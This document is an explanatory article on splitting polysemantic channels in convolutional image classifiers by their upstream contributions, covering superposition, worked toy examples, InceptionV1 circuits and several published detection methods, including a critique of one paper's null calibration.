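# Splitting polysemantic convolutional channels by their upstream circuits

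## What is a polysemantic channel, and what does it mean to split one?

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers to make a prediction, usually the name of what the image shows. Each layer produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, and a high number means that the pattern the channel responds to is present at that position. The pattern may be an edge or a curve in early layers, and a snout or a wheel in late layers. People who want to understand how a network makes its predictions often start by asking what each channel responds to.

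Some channels respond to one kind of thing, while others respond to two or more unrelated things. Researchers call the second kind polysemantic, borrowing the linguists' term for words with several meanings. One way to separate a channel's meanings is to find which channels in the previous layer supply the signal for each. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks from their internal parts.

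### Channels, kernels and activations

A convolutional layer computes each of its channels from the channels in the previous layer, called its upstream channels. Each channel has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for every upstream channel. Kernels are often 1×1 or 3×3. To compute the channel's value at one position, the layer places each kernel over a patch of its upstream channel, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. The sum of these results across all upstream channels, plus a constant called the bias, is the channel's pre-activation at that position. The layer repeats this calculation across the whole image with the same kernels and bias.

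The network then passes the pre-activation through a nonlinear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the activation, and the next layer receives only that. Many networks also rescale and shift the total before the ReLU, a step called batch normalisation. The rescaling is fixed after training, so it can be folded into the weights and the bias, and the description above still holds. Papers often call a channel a "neuron" or a "unit". *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" more strictly, for a channel at a single position, but most of the work on splitting does not make this distinction.

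A network's weights aren't labelled, so researchers find out what a channel responds to by experiment. The usual method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record how strongly the channel activates on each one, and look at the highest-ranked images. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) took the 100 highest-ranked images per channel and cropped each to the part that had driven the activation. Cropping matters because a channel may respond to a strip of vegetation on the horizon in photographs that also contain unrelated aeroplanes and boats.

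Top-activating images show only correlation. If every wheel in the collection sits on a road, researchers can't use the ranking to distinguish a wheel channel from a road channel. They therefore also use feature visualisation by optimisation, starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. However, this method tends to produce one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel whose optimised image suggested the tops of dog heads, with eyes. More varied optimised images pointed to fur texture instead, as did real photographs, including one of a spoon with roughly the right texture and colour.

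### Polysemantic channels and superposition

Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, is a good example of a polysemantic channel. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that the image patches that activate this channel most strongly come from pictures of digital clocks and cauliflowers. When they optimised an image to activate the channel, it contained parts of both. Dreyer and colleagues report similar pairs in the same kind of network, including shaggy dogs with mazes and printed letters with orcas.

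A channel is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, but it can be hard to tell whether things are unrelated. A channel that fires on dog heads facing either left or right has a single meaning, because both cases are dog heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls such channels multifaceted and reserves "polysemantic" for channels whose cases share nothing. Its example is a channel in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked that the channel was not detecting some subtle property common to cats and cars. Images optimised to activate the channel contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, each recognisable on its own. In other cases, the common feature is easy to miss. Dreyer and colleagues describe a channel that fires on toy windmills and on dogs, where the shared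 feature is the triangular shape of the blades and ears. A channel with a single meaning is called monosemantic, and whether a given channel counts as monosemantic depends partly on how good the observer is at spotting what its cases have in common.

The best-known explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, and the number of dimensions here is the number of channels in the layer. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A layer can give each feature one of these directions, but because the directions overlap slightly, when one feature is present, others appear to be slightly present too. If features are sparse,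 meaning that each is absent from most images, they seldom occur together and the overlap does little harm. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. As they made the features rarer, the network began to store more of them at overlapping angles.

Channels can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose two channels carry two features, with a dog producing the activations (1, 0.5) and a car producing (0.5, 1). Two dimensions are enough for two features, and a later layer can recover both, but each channel responds to both dogs and cars because the features do not line up with the channels. Hesse and colleagues list this misalignment alongside superposition as a possible cause of polysemanticity. Splitting a channel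 by its inputs requires that the meanings reach the channel by different routes, but it does not require knowing which cause applies.

### What each upstream channel contributes

The routes are visible because of how a layer does its arithmetic. Take a 1×1 kernel first, where each upstream channel has a single weight. Write $q_i$ for the activation of upstream channel $i$ at some position, $w_i$ for its weight and $b$ for the bias. The pre-activation $z$ at that position is

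$$z = b + w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + \dots + w_n q_n .$$

Each upstream channel contributes exactly one term to the pre-activation. The list of these terms, $c = (w_1 q_1, \dots, w_n q_n)$, is the contribution vector of that activation, and its entries plus the bias sum exactly to the pre-activation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the splitting methods, starts from this identity.

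A larger kernel changes little. The documentation of the software library PyTorch, in its page on *Conv2d*, defines the output of a convolutional layer as the bias plus a sum over input channels, each passed through its own kernel. So there is still one term per upstream channel, and the term is now itself a small sum over the positions $\delta$ that the kernel covers:

$$z(p) = b + \sum_i c_i(p), \qquad c_i(p) = \sum_{\delta} w_i(\delta)\, q_i(p+\delta).$$

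If a 3×3 kernel has the weight 2 along its top row and 0 elsewhere, and the upstream channel has the value 0.5 at the three positions under that row, the contribution is 3 × (2 × 0.5) = 3. Summing over the kernel loses some detail, because a channel that adds to the sum at the top of the patch and subtracts the same amount at the bottom gets a contribution of zero, just like an inactive channel. Anyone who needs the detail can keep one entry for each channel and position, which makes the vector nine times as long.

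An invented channel shows why contribution vectors are useful. It has six upstream channels, which respond to windows, wheels, car bodies, snouts, fur and plain edges. Its weights are (2, 2, 1, 2, 1.5, 1) and its bias is −1. The table gives the arithmetic for one image of a car and one of a dog.

| Upstream channel | Weight | Input, car | Contribution, car | Input, dog | Contribution, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
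| window | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| wheel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| car body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| snout | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| fur | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bias | | | −1 | | −1 |
| pre-activation | | | 6 | | 7 |

Both pre-activations are positive, so the ReLU passes them unchanged and the next layer receives a 6 or a 7. Neither number is enough to tell whether the image contained a car or a dog; a later layer needs other channels to distinguish them. The weights do not help much either, because six are positive and similar in size, with no sign that three belong together and two others belong together. The grouping appears only when the weights are multiplied by the inputs from a particular image.

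Researchers commonly compare two contribution vectors using cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here only the edge channel contributes to both images, so the dot product is 1 × 1 = 1. The lengths are √15 and √26, and the similarity is 1/(√15 × √26), or about 0.05. Cosine similarity does not depend on overall strength. A car image with every input doubled would have the contributions (6, 4, 2, 0, 0, 2), which point in the same direction as before. Bağcı and colleagues scale all their contribution vectors to the same length before comparing them because they want to know which upstream channels took part, whatever the size of the response.

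Real channels are messier. For the clock and cauliflower channel, Hesse and colleagues averaged the contributions over the training images of each class and got a similarity of 0.47 between the two averages. That is low enough for them to count the channel as polysemantic, but the averages still overlap considerably, far more than if they shared only one edge channel. Real weights can also be negative, in which case an active upstream channel makes a negative contribution and lowers the total.

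Hesse and colleagues, like Dreyer and colleagues, calculate their numbers using attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of a network contributed to a result. They multiply each upstream activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the channel's activation changes with that upstream activation. Across a single convolution followed by a ReLU, the gradient equals the weight whenever the pre-activation is positive, so gradient times activation equals $w_i q_i$ and the estimate is exact. Across several layers, the estimate is in general only an approximation.

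### Virtual neurons and explicit sub-units

Suppose the contribution vectors of a channel's strongest activations fall into two clumps. There are two quite different things one can do with that.

One can split a channel by sorting its activations, without changing the network. Each time the channel fires, the analyst computes the contribution vector, finds the closest clump, and labels the activation with it, for example "6, car" or "7, dog". Dreyer and colleagues call each clump a virtual neuron, though it exists only in the analysis.

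Alternatively, one can rebuild the channel by replacing the single unit and its six incoming weights with two explicit sub-units, each with its own incoming weights. In the toy case, the car sub-unit would keep the weights from window, wheel and car body and have zeros for snout and fur, and the dog sub-unit would have the reverse. The edge weight and the bias belong to both, so someone has to decide how to handle them. Unlike using a virtual neuron, rebuilding the channel can also change how the network behaves. A split has output preservation if the network with sub-units computes exactly what the original did.

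Either kind of split is most clearly useful for reading a circuit, a set of channels and the weights between them that together compute some feature. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, since a weight can be understood once one knows what the channels at both ends stand for. Polysemantic channels make this harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They hoped it might be possible to "unfold" a network into one whose channels each had a single meaning. Virtual neurons already help, because each activation has a label identifying which meaning applied.

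A label is much less useful for feature visualisation, which optimises an image to increase a number. The only number available for a polysemantic channel, its activation, mixes the meanings. This is Hesse and colleagues' main argument for explicit sub-units. When they optimised images for the two halves of channel 1660, clock and cauliflower were largely separated, though faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image.

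Direct intervention also requires explicit sub-units. Switching off the whole toy channel would remove its evidence for both dogs and cars, whereas switching off only the car sub-unit would keep nearly all of the dog signal. Bağcı and colleagues intervened on sub-units in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words. They looked for the sub-units that most supported the answer "yes" to a question such as whether there was a cake in the image, and drove those sub-units strongly negative. In their example, the new caption left out the cake but still described the rest of the scene.

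## Why would different meanings arrive through different upstream channels?

The best-known example of meanings reaching a channel by different routes comes from InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues traced how one layer builds a car detector and how the next layer mixes the car feature with dog features.

### The car detector

Channel 447 of mixed4c, a layer in InceptionV1, responds to cars. To find out how, Olah and colleagues examined the weights connecting it to the previous layer, mixed4b. They picked out three channels there, 237, 373 and 491, which respond to windows, wheels and car bodies.

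Each of the three has its own kernel, and the position of the weights within it matters. The window kernel is positive at the top and negative at the bottom, and the wheel kernel is the reverse, so the channel responds to windows above wheels. To simplify, suppose each kernel has only three cells, one above the other, with weights (1, 0, −1) for windows and (−1, 0, 1) for wheels. A car with a window of strength 2 in the top cell and a wheel of strength 2 in the bottom cell contributes 2 + 2 = 4. The same car upside down contributes −4. An office block with windows of strength 2 in all three cells contributes 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, even though the window channel is highly active. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, argue that the car detector is selective because some inputs subtract from the total, and that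 excitation alone would not be enough.

The diagram simplifies the route from mixed4b to mixed4c. Many of the channels that Olah and colleagues discuss sit behind a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces a layer's channels to a much smaller number before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. They multiplied the two sets of weights together and presented the product as one kernel, which ignores a ReLU in between. This is a reasonable way to read a circuit, but it matters for splitting because the channels directly upstream are actually the bottleneck channels. *Visualizing Weights* describes those as often polysemantic, because so much information has to pass through so few of them.

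### From one car channel to several dog channels

Car channel 447 feeds several channels in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem to respond mainly to dogs, including channels 241, 277 and 417. As a result, these channels also respond to cars, and mixed4d has no separate car channel.

Olah and colleagues were struck that the network first had a clean car channel and then mixed the car signal with something else. This order suggested to them that the mixing serves a purpose. If the network had never detected cars separately from dogs, polysemantic channels might simply be hard to avoid. They explain the mixing as superposition. Spreading the car feature over existing channels leaves more channels free for important tasks, and a later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

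An invented example shows how the recovery can work. Three channels each respond to one breed of dog, so a poodle produces the activations (1, 0, 0), a terrier (0, 1, 0) and a husky (0, 0, 1). A car produces (1, 1, 1). A later channel with the weights (2, −1, −1) outputs 2 for a poodle and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for a car, so it detects poodles but not cars. Another channel, with the weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −2, gives 1 for a car and −1 for any single dog, which the ReLU turns into 0. The three channels therefore carry four features. A photograph of all three dogs together also produces (1, 1, 1), so the later channels can't distinguish it from a car, but this matters little if such photographs are rare.

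### The hypothesis of one circuit per meaning

The splitting methods generalise from cases like this one. Dreyer and colleagues most directly state the hypothesis that a channel is polysemantic because several circuits share it, one for each meaning. On this view, a dog circuit and a car circuit happen to meet at channel 417 of mixed4d. If that is right, the contribution vectors of the channel's strongest activations should form a separate cluster for each meaning. Bağcı and colleagues likewise search for distinct groups of upstream units associated with different concepts.

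Different meanings might not arrive through different upstream channels. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) describes this possibility for a channel that responds to cats and cars. Cats and cars might share a visual feature that people overlook because the categories seem so different. A single computation would then produce both responses, and nobody could isolate the part responsible for cats.

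The car case is good evidence against that alternative, at least in mixed4d. Channel 447 in mixed4c responds to cars and not to dogs, so on a picture of a dog its activation is about zero, and it contributes almost nothing whatever its weight. The dog signal must come from other channels in mixed4c. The two meanings may still share some inputs, such as edges, but at least one important input contributes only to the car response.

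It is much weaker evidence for the general claim, because it is a single case and an unusually favourable one, with a clean car channel directly upstream. The channels one layer later, in mixed4e, read from mixed4d, where dog channels already carry the car signal. In the invented example, a channel with a weight of 1 on each of the three dog channels would have the contribution vector (1, 1, 1) for a car and (1, 0, 0) for a poodle, giving a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58. That is close to the 0.47 that Hesse and colleagues measured between clocks and cauliflowers, though those may overlap for other reasons. A clustering method might still separate the car from the poodle, because the proportions differ. But no set of upstream channels belongs to cars alone any more, so cutting the car's inputs would also cut the poodle's. The cat-and-car channel that Olah and colleagues describe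 is number 55 in mixed4e, so its car signal may well arrive in this mixed form.

Upstream channels can also be polysemantic. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Channel 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur, both in the same orientation. A contribution vector has only one entry for channel 376, so it can't show which of the two a later channel was using. Gorton presents this as an early report based on examples and does not say how common such channels are.

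### One meaning by two routes

The hypothesis predicts that different meanings will arrive through different upstream channels. But different upstream channels can also carry the same meaning, as they do in another circuit that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

ImageNet contains around a hundred breeds of dog, and the network has many channels for recognising them. A four-layer circuit that detects dog heads keeps two mirrored pathways for three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. The network then joins them in channels that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". In the kernels that join the pathways, the positive weights extend from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in another for right-facing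 heads, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

The network could have used something cruder, such as a channel that detects eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced two separate pathways. Causal evidence also indicates that the network uses them. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

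Suppose someone applied a splitting method to one of the joined channels. If a left-facing dog head contributed (5, 0) through the two pathways and a right-facing one contributed (0, 5), their cosine similarity would be 0, lower than the 0.05 between the unrelated car and dog in the earlier toy channel. A clustering method would find two clusters and produce two virtual neurons, although the channel has one meaning.

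Real contribution vectors would probably overlap more than this, because some parts of a head also influence the later detectors directly, without passing through the left and right pathways, as Olah and colleagues note. Someone studying how the network handles pose might reasonably want to separate the two cases. But the clumps show only that the channel has two routes into it. Deciding whether it has two meanings requires looking at the images in each clump or comparing them with another model, and both rely on information from outside the circuit.

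More recent work suggests that this kind of joining occurs in more than one set of channels. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) re-examined layers mixed4a to mixed4e using features from sparse autoencoders instead of channels. One way it traced connections was to remove a feature's activation and find the feature in the next layer that changed most. In one circuit, a feature for animals facing left and a feature for animals facing right, both in mixed4b, fed a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c. That feature then fed several in mixed4d, including one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The paper gives examples rather than a full catalogue, and this animal circuit adds no evidence about the car circuit.

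### The connections left out of the diagram

The diagram of the car detector shows three kernels, but mixed4b has 512 channels, so the diagram leaves out the other 509. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies choosing these three, and how much of the car channel's response would remain without the rest. The missing connections could matter even if each is tiny. In the toy channel, windows, wheels and car bodies contributed 6 in total to the response to a car. If 509 other channels added 0.02 each, together they would add about 10.

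*Visualizing Weights*, which came out of the same project as the car circuit, acknowledges much of this. It generally looked at the largest weights, because the long tail of small ones soon becomes impractical to examine. It says "We don't know" how much that tail matters, but adds that polysemantic channels are a reason to suspect it matters a good deal. This is a particular worry for splitting, since small weights may carry a channel's less obvious meaning.

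There is some evidence that the diagram is broadly right. For each position in the car channel's kernels, *Visualizing Weights* combines the weights to all the upstream channels and optimises an image for that combination. The images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones, so including the channels missing from the diagram doesn't change the overall pattern. However, the technique produces only one image per position, so it can't capture a position that responds to several very different things, which makes it least useful for the polysemantic channels that people want to split.

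A connection can also look unimportant because two strong effects cancel. Channel 345 in mixed3b detects boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, whichever side the fine pattern is on. Some channels two layers back excite it in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other. When *Visualizing Weights* multiplied the weights through both layers, the two effects cancelled and the connection seemed to vanish. Liu and colleagues found a similar cancellation in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One unit was active on pictures of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for 3, because its strong positive and negative paths to that score nearly cancelled.

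These problems weaken the car diagram more than the splitting methods, which do not start from a few large weights. Because a contribution vector covers every upstream channel for one image, it still shows effects that cancel only when averaged over different images. In 2021, *Visualizing Weights* suggested a similar approach, factoring the gradients over many images to find the main cases, but left it for later work. Effects that cancel within a single image, like those of the office block's windows, still disappear when the kernel is summed.

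Hamblin and colleagues also point out that methods that look back only one layer give an incomplete explanation. Even if windows, wheels and car bodies fully explain the car channel, the window channel still needs explaining. They therefore extend their diagrams back to the pixels, and they test each one by deleting the kernels it omits and comparing the channel's activations before and after. For one channel in AlexNet, an older image classifier, they kept 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it, and the activations on 2,000 images still correlated highly with the originals. Other channels lost their original pattern of responses while many more kernels remained.

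## Which channels have several meanings, and how many does each have?

Olah and colleagues found the car circuit by studying one network by hand. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels, so splitting the polysemantic ones requires an automatic way to find them. Two published tests use a second model to look for distinct groups among a channel's top-activating images. A third compares the channel's upstream inputs for different classes of image.

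### Distances between top-activating images

Dreyer and colleagues run CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, on the 100 cropped images that activate a channel most. CLIP turns a picture or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar pictures usually get nearby embeddings. The researchers then divide the 100 embeddings into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places two centres, assigns each embedding to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

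Write $D_{ij}$ for the distance between the embeddings of images $i$ and $j$, and $c_i$ for the cluster that contains image $i$. The score is

$$\rho^{\text{inter}} - \rho^{\text{intra}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{c_i \neq c_j} D_{ij} \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j,\; c_i = c_j} D_{ij},$$

the average distance between images in different clusters minus the average distance between images in the same cluster. A high score means that the images form two well-separated groups.

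In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 channels stand out as polysemantic. One of them, channel 696, responds to dog faces and to text or horizontal lines. Dreyer and colleagues set no cut-off, so this count is a rough reading of the distribution and may cover only the clearest cases. They judged three of five randomly chosen channels to be polysemantic. If only 300 channels in the layer were polysemantic, a random five would include three or more only about 3% of the time.

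A positive score is weak evidence by itself, because k-means splits any data into two clusters. For example, the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced and form no groups, but k-means still splits them into {0, 1} and {2, 3}. The average distance is 1 within clusters and 2 between them, so the score is 1.

Fixing the number of clusters at two also lowers the scores of channels with three meanings. Suppose a channel's images form three tight, equally large groups, each at distance 1 from the others. K-means has to put two of the groups together, which raises the average distance within clusters to about 0.4 and lowers the score to 0.6. Two equally tight groups would have scored 1. Channel 1177 seems to be a real example. Its images lie far apart overall, but dividing them in two helps little, apparently because the channel has three meanings. Channel 141, one of the five chosen at random,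 also seems to have three meanings.

Some of the same researchers later changed the score in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025). They still formed two clusters, but added up the embeddings in each and took one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. To compare this score with human judgement, they showed people recruited online the top 20 image patches for a channel and asked how many themes they saw. The new score correlated well with the answers, and did clearly better than the gain in similarity within clusters, which is closer to the 2024 score. However, the researchers counted "two" and "three or more" as the same answer, so the study tested whether people saw several themes, not how many.

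The choice of score may also affect broader conclusions. With the 2024 score, clustering seemed to help less in ResNet-34, which has only 512 channels in the layer, than in ResNet-101. This may mean that ResNet-34 is less polysemantic, which would be surprising if superposition causes polysemanticity, since a narrower layer has less room for its features. With the newer score, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues report higher polysemanticity in ResNet-18, another narrow network, and suggest lack of room as the reason.

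### Comparing contributions between classes

Hesse and colleagues look for channels that matter to more than one ImageNet class, then check whether each channel depends on the same upstream channels for all of those classes. They do not use a second model.

To decide whether channel $c$ matters to class $t$, they use attribution to estimate how much each channel in the layer contributed to the network's score for that class. Write $A_c(x)$ for channel $c$'s contribution on image $x$, and $X_t$ for the training images of the class. The channel is relevant to the class if

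$$\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x \in X_t}\left[\frac{A_c(x)}{\sum_i A_i(x)} > \tau\right] > p .$$

The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.03$ and $p = 0.75$, a channel must supply more than 3% of the total in more than three quarters of the images. This test is demanding in a layer with 2,048 channels, where the average share is about 0.05%.

A channel that is relevant to two classes might still have one meaning. A fur channel, for example, could be relevant to dozens of dog breeds. Hesse and colleagues therefore average the channel's contribution vectors over the images of each class. If $\bar c_1$ and $\bar c_2$ are the averages for the two classes, they call the channel polysemantic when

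$$\frac{\bar c_1 \cdot \bar c_2}{\lVert \bar c_1 \rVert \, \lVert \bar c_2 \rVert} < \gamma, \qquad \gamma = 0.5 .$$

In the earlier toy channel, the contributions for a car and a dog had a similarity of 0.05, so the channel would easily count as polysemantic if these were class averages. The clock and cauliflower channel, at 0.47, only just qualifies. The invented channel that reads from three dog channels, all of which also respond to cars, would not qualify. Its contributions for a car and a poodle had a similarity of 0.58, so the two would count as a single meaning.

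Much depends on $\gamma$, which Hesse and colleagues chose using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. They looked up every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel. Two dog breeds are a few links apart in WordNet, while a clock and a cauliflower are many links apart. Almost all the pairs with a contribution similarity below 0.5 had very low WordNet similarity, which suggests that the test rarely splits a channel between closely related classes such as two dog breeds.

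This is a limited check. Two ImageNet classes picked at random will usually be far apart in WordNet as well. WordNet doesn't record appearance, so it can't show that two unrelated objects share a shape. Checking the pairs below 0.5 also doesn't show how many polysemantic channels have pairs above 0.5. Hesse and colleagues say they picked $\tau$, $p$ and $\gamma$ by hand, and that other applications may need stricter or looser values.

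Averaging over classes can keep the test from mistaking one meaning for two. The dog-head channel described earlier receives left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, with contributions of (5, 0) and (0, 5). If the photographs of two breeds each show half the dogs facing left, both breeds have the average (2.5, 2.5). Their similarity is 1, and the test correctly finds one meaning.

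The same averaging can hide two real meanings. Suppose a channel responds to dogs and, through different upstream channels, to lawns. If two breeds often appear on lawns in the training images, both averages contain the same mixture, and the test does not detect the second meaning. The test also excludes any channel whose second meaning is relevant in only 70% of a class's images. Hesse and colleagues suspect that their method works better in later layers, where channels correspond more closely to what class labels describe.

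### The Polysemanticity Index

Both tests depend on thresholds or on reading a distribution by eye. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to measure how far a channel's images differ from what chance would produce. They take a channel's 50 top-activating patches from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, and embed them with CLIP. They then run k-means with two, three, four and five clusters and calculate three scores.

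The geometric score $S$ measures how well the clusters separate. For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, so a patch with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ gets 0.75. Gupta and Kumar average the silhouettes over the patches, choose the number of clusters that gives the highest average, and use that average as $S$.

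The class score $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels. It is the normalised mutual information between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they are independent.

The naming score $D$ uses 1,602 text prompts. For each cluster, Gupta and Kumar average the embeddings, find the two prompts most similar to that average, and subtract the lower similarity from the higher. $D$ is the average of these differences across clusters. It doesn't compare clusters with each other, although Gupta and Kumar present it as a measure of how distinct the clusters are. Two clusters that both matched "dog" clearly better than any other prompt would get a high $D$.

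To calibrate each score, they calculate it on 20 randomised versions of the data, known as the null. They then convert the real score to a number between 0 and 1. For the geometric score,

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{S-\mu_S}{\sigma_S + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the null scores and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A score exactly at the level of chance becomes 0.5. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three calibrated scores,

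$$\text{PSI} = \hat S \, \hat Q \, \hat D ,$$

so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.125, and a single low score pulls the index down.

For $Q$, the null shuffles the cluster labels, which is a sensible way to break any link with the classes. For $S$, it applies a random rotation to the whole set of 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings. This does not work, because the silhouette depends only on the distances between points, and rotation leaves those unchanged. Every rotated set has the same $S$ as the original, so the null mean $\mu_S$ equals $S$. This gives $z = 0$ and $\hat S = 0.5$ for every channel, whether its images form two tight groups or one shapeless cloud. K-means can give slightly different clusters from different starting points, but any variation this causes is not evidence about the channel.

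The published results don't fit this null. Gupta and Kumar report how often each score ranks a real channel above a randomised one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For $\hat S$ alone, they report 1.000 in layer4, the last group of layers in ResNet-50, and 0.960 in layer3, the group before it. Rotation preserves all of the geometric structure, so both figures should have been about 0.5, but Gupta and Kumar explain them by saying that rotation destroys that structure. They may have computed a different null from the one they describe, for instance by rotating each embedding separately. That would scatter the points at random, and almost any set of natural photographs would look more clustered than those points, including photographs from a monosemantic channel.

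As described, the index is just half of $\hat Q \hat D$, and it doesn't test whether the clusters are further apart than expected by chance. A better null for $S$ would be random points from a single cluster with the same overall spread as the real embeddings.

This also affects the main finding, that polysemanticity increases with depth. The median index in layer4 is higher than the index of three quarters of layer3 channels. But $Q$ and $D$ are higher for clusters that match a class or a name, and channels closer to the network's output tend to match one anyway. The highest-scoring channels in layer3 respond to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, which occur across many classes. A layer3 channel that combined two unrelated textures could score low despite having two meanings. The difference between the layers may therefore partly reflect how easy the clusters are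 to name.

The ranking of channels is also unstable. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 gave a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave $D$ scores that had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the original scores across 200 channels. Gupta and Kumar tested some of the clusters on the network itself by swapping image patches, but only for ten channels that already had a high index.

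### Counting the meanings

Most of the layer4 channels with a high index, which were already thought to be polysemantic, were best described by two or three clusters of images, and few needed four or five. The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so this method could not assign a channel only one. The result therefore doesn't show how many channels have a single cluster.

If the number of clusters isn't fixed in advance, a method needs another rule for how different two groups must be to count as separate. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) uses a distance threshold. It clusters the layer's activations on a channel's top images by merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than the threshold. For a channel that responds to apples, sports and a few net-like patterns, a threshold of 15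 gave three clusters, while anything from about 16 to 28 would have given two. Another channel had separate clusters for scuba divers and for underwater scenes such as coral, which merged at a higher threshold. Neither grouping is obviously wrong, since a diver is part of an underwater scene.

Newer methods, including those of Bağcı and colleagues and *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues), choose the number of groups automatically, but they still need a rule for when two groups are different enough. Such a rule can be tested where the answer is known. *DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar) tested a later index that estimates the number of groups from the data. The index's ranking correlated 0.755 with the truth on a benchmark of toy models, but 0.255 on a small network trained to do modular arithmetic, where a separate mathematical analysis provides the answer.

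### Channel 271

The tests can also disagree about whether a channel has more than one meaning. In the ResNet-50 that Dreyer and colleagues studied, channel 271 responds to both dogs and toy windmills, apparently because ears and blades are triangular. The dogs and windmills form separate clusters in CLIP's embeddings, so a test based on CLIP points to two meanings, but clustering the upstream contributions does not reproduce that division. Dreyer and colleagues note that for abstract features like this one, the contributions can be close together even when the CLIP embeddings are far apart. They saw something similar in channel 1032, which responds to lines spreading out from a centre and whose images CLIP seems to divide by the kind of object they show.

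If the same triangle detectors upstream supply the signal for both ears and blades, the test Hesse and colleagues use would give a high similarity, indicating one meaning. Splitting the channel by its inputs would also achieve little, because a sub-unit that kept the triangle inputs would respond to both. Dreyer and colleagues lean towards this view and treat the case as a disadvantage of evaluating with CLIP. But they also ask whether the goal should be to separate things that look different or things that are different to the network.

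*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, supports counting a single meaning here. It defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. By that definition, "triangle of roughly this size" is a concept just as "dog" is. Upstream contributions can't always determine how many meanings a channel has either, as the two pathways for dog heads show.

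Testing more images could at least show whether the shared feature is real. The LessWrong post *what are polysemantic neurons* describes such a test for a channel that responds to cats and cars. If the channel detects sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. For channel 271, one could try sails, tents and slices of pizza. A strong response to all of them would be evidence for a single triangle feature, whereas a response only to ears and windmill blades would suggest that the observer has read triangles into the channel's responses.

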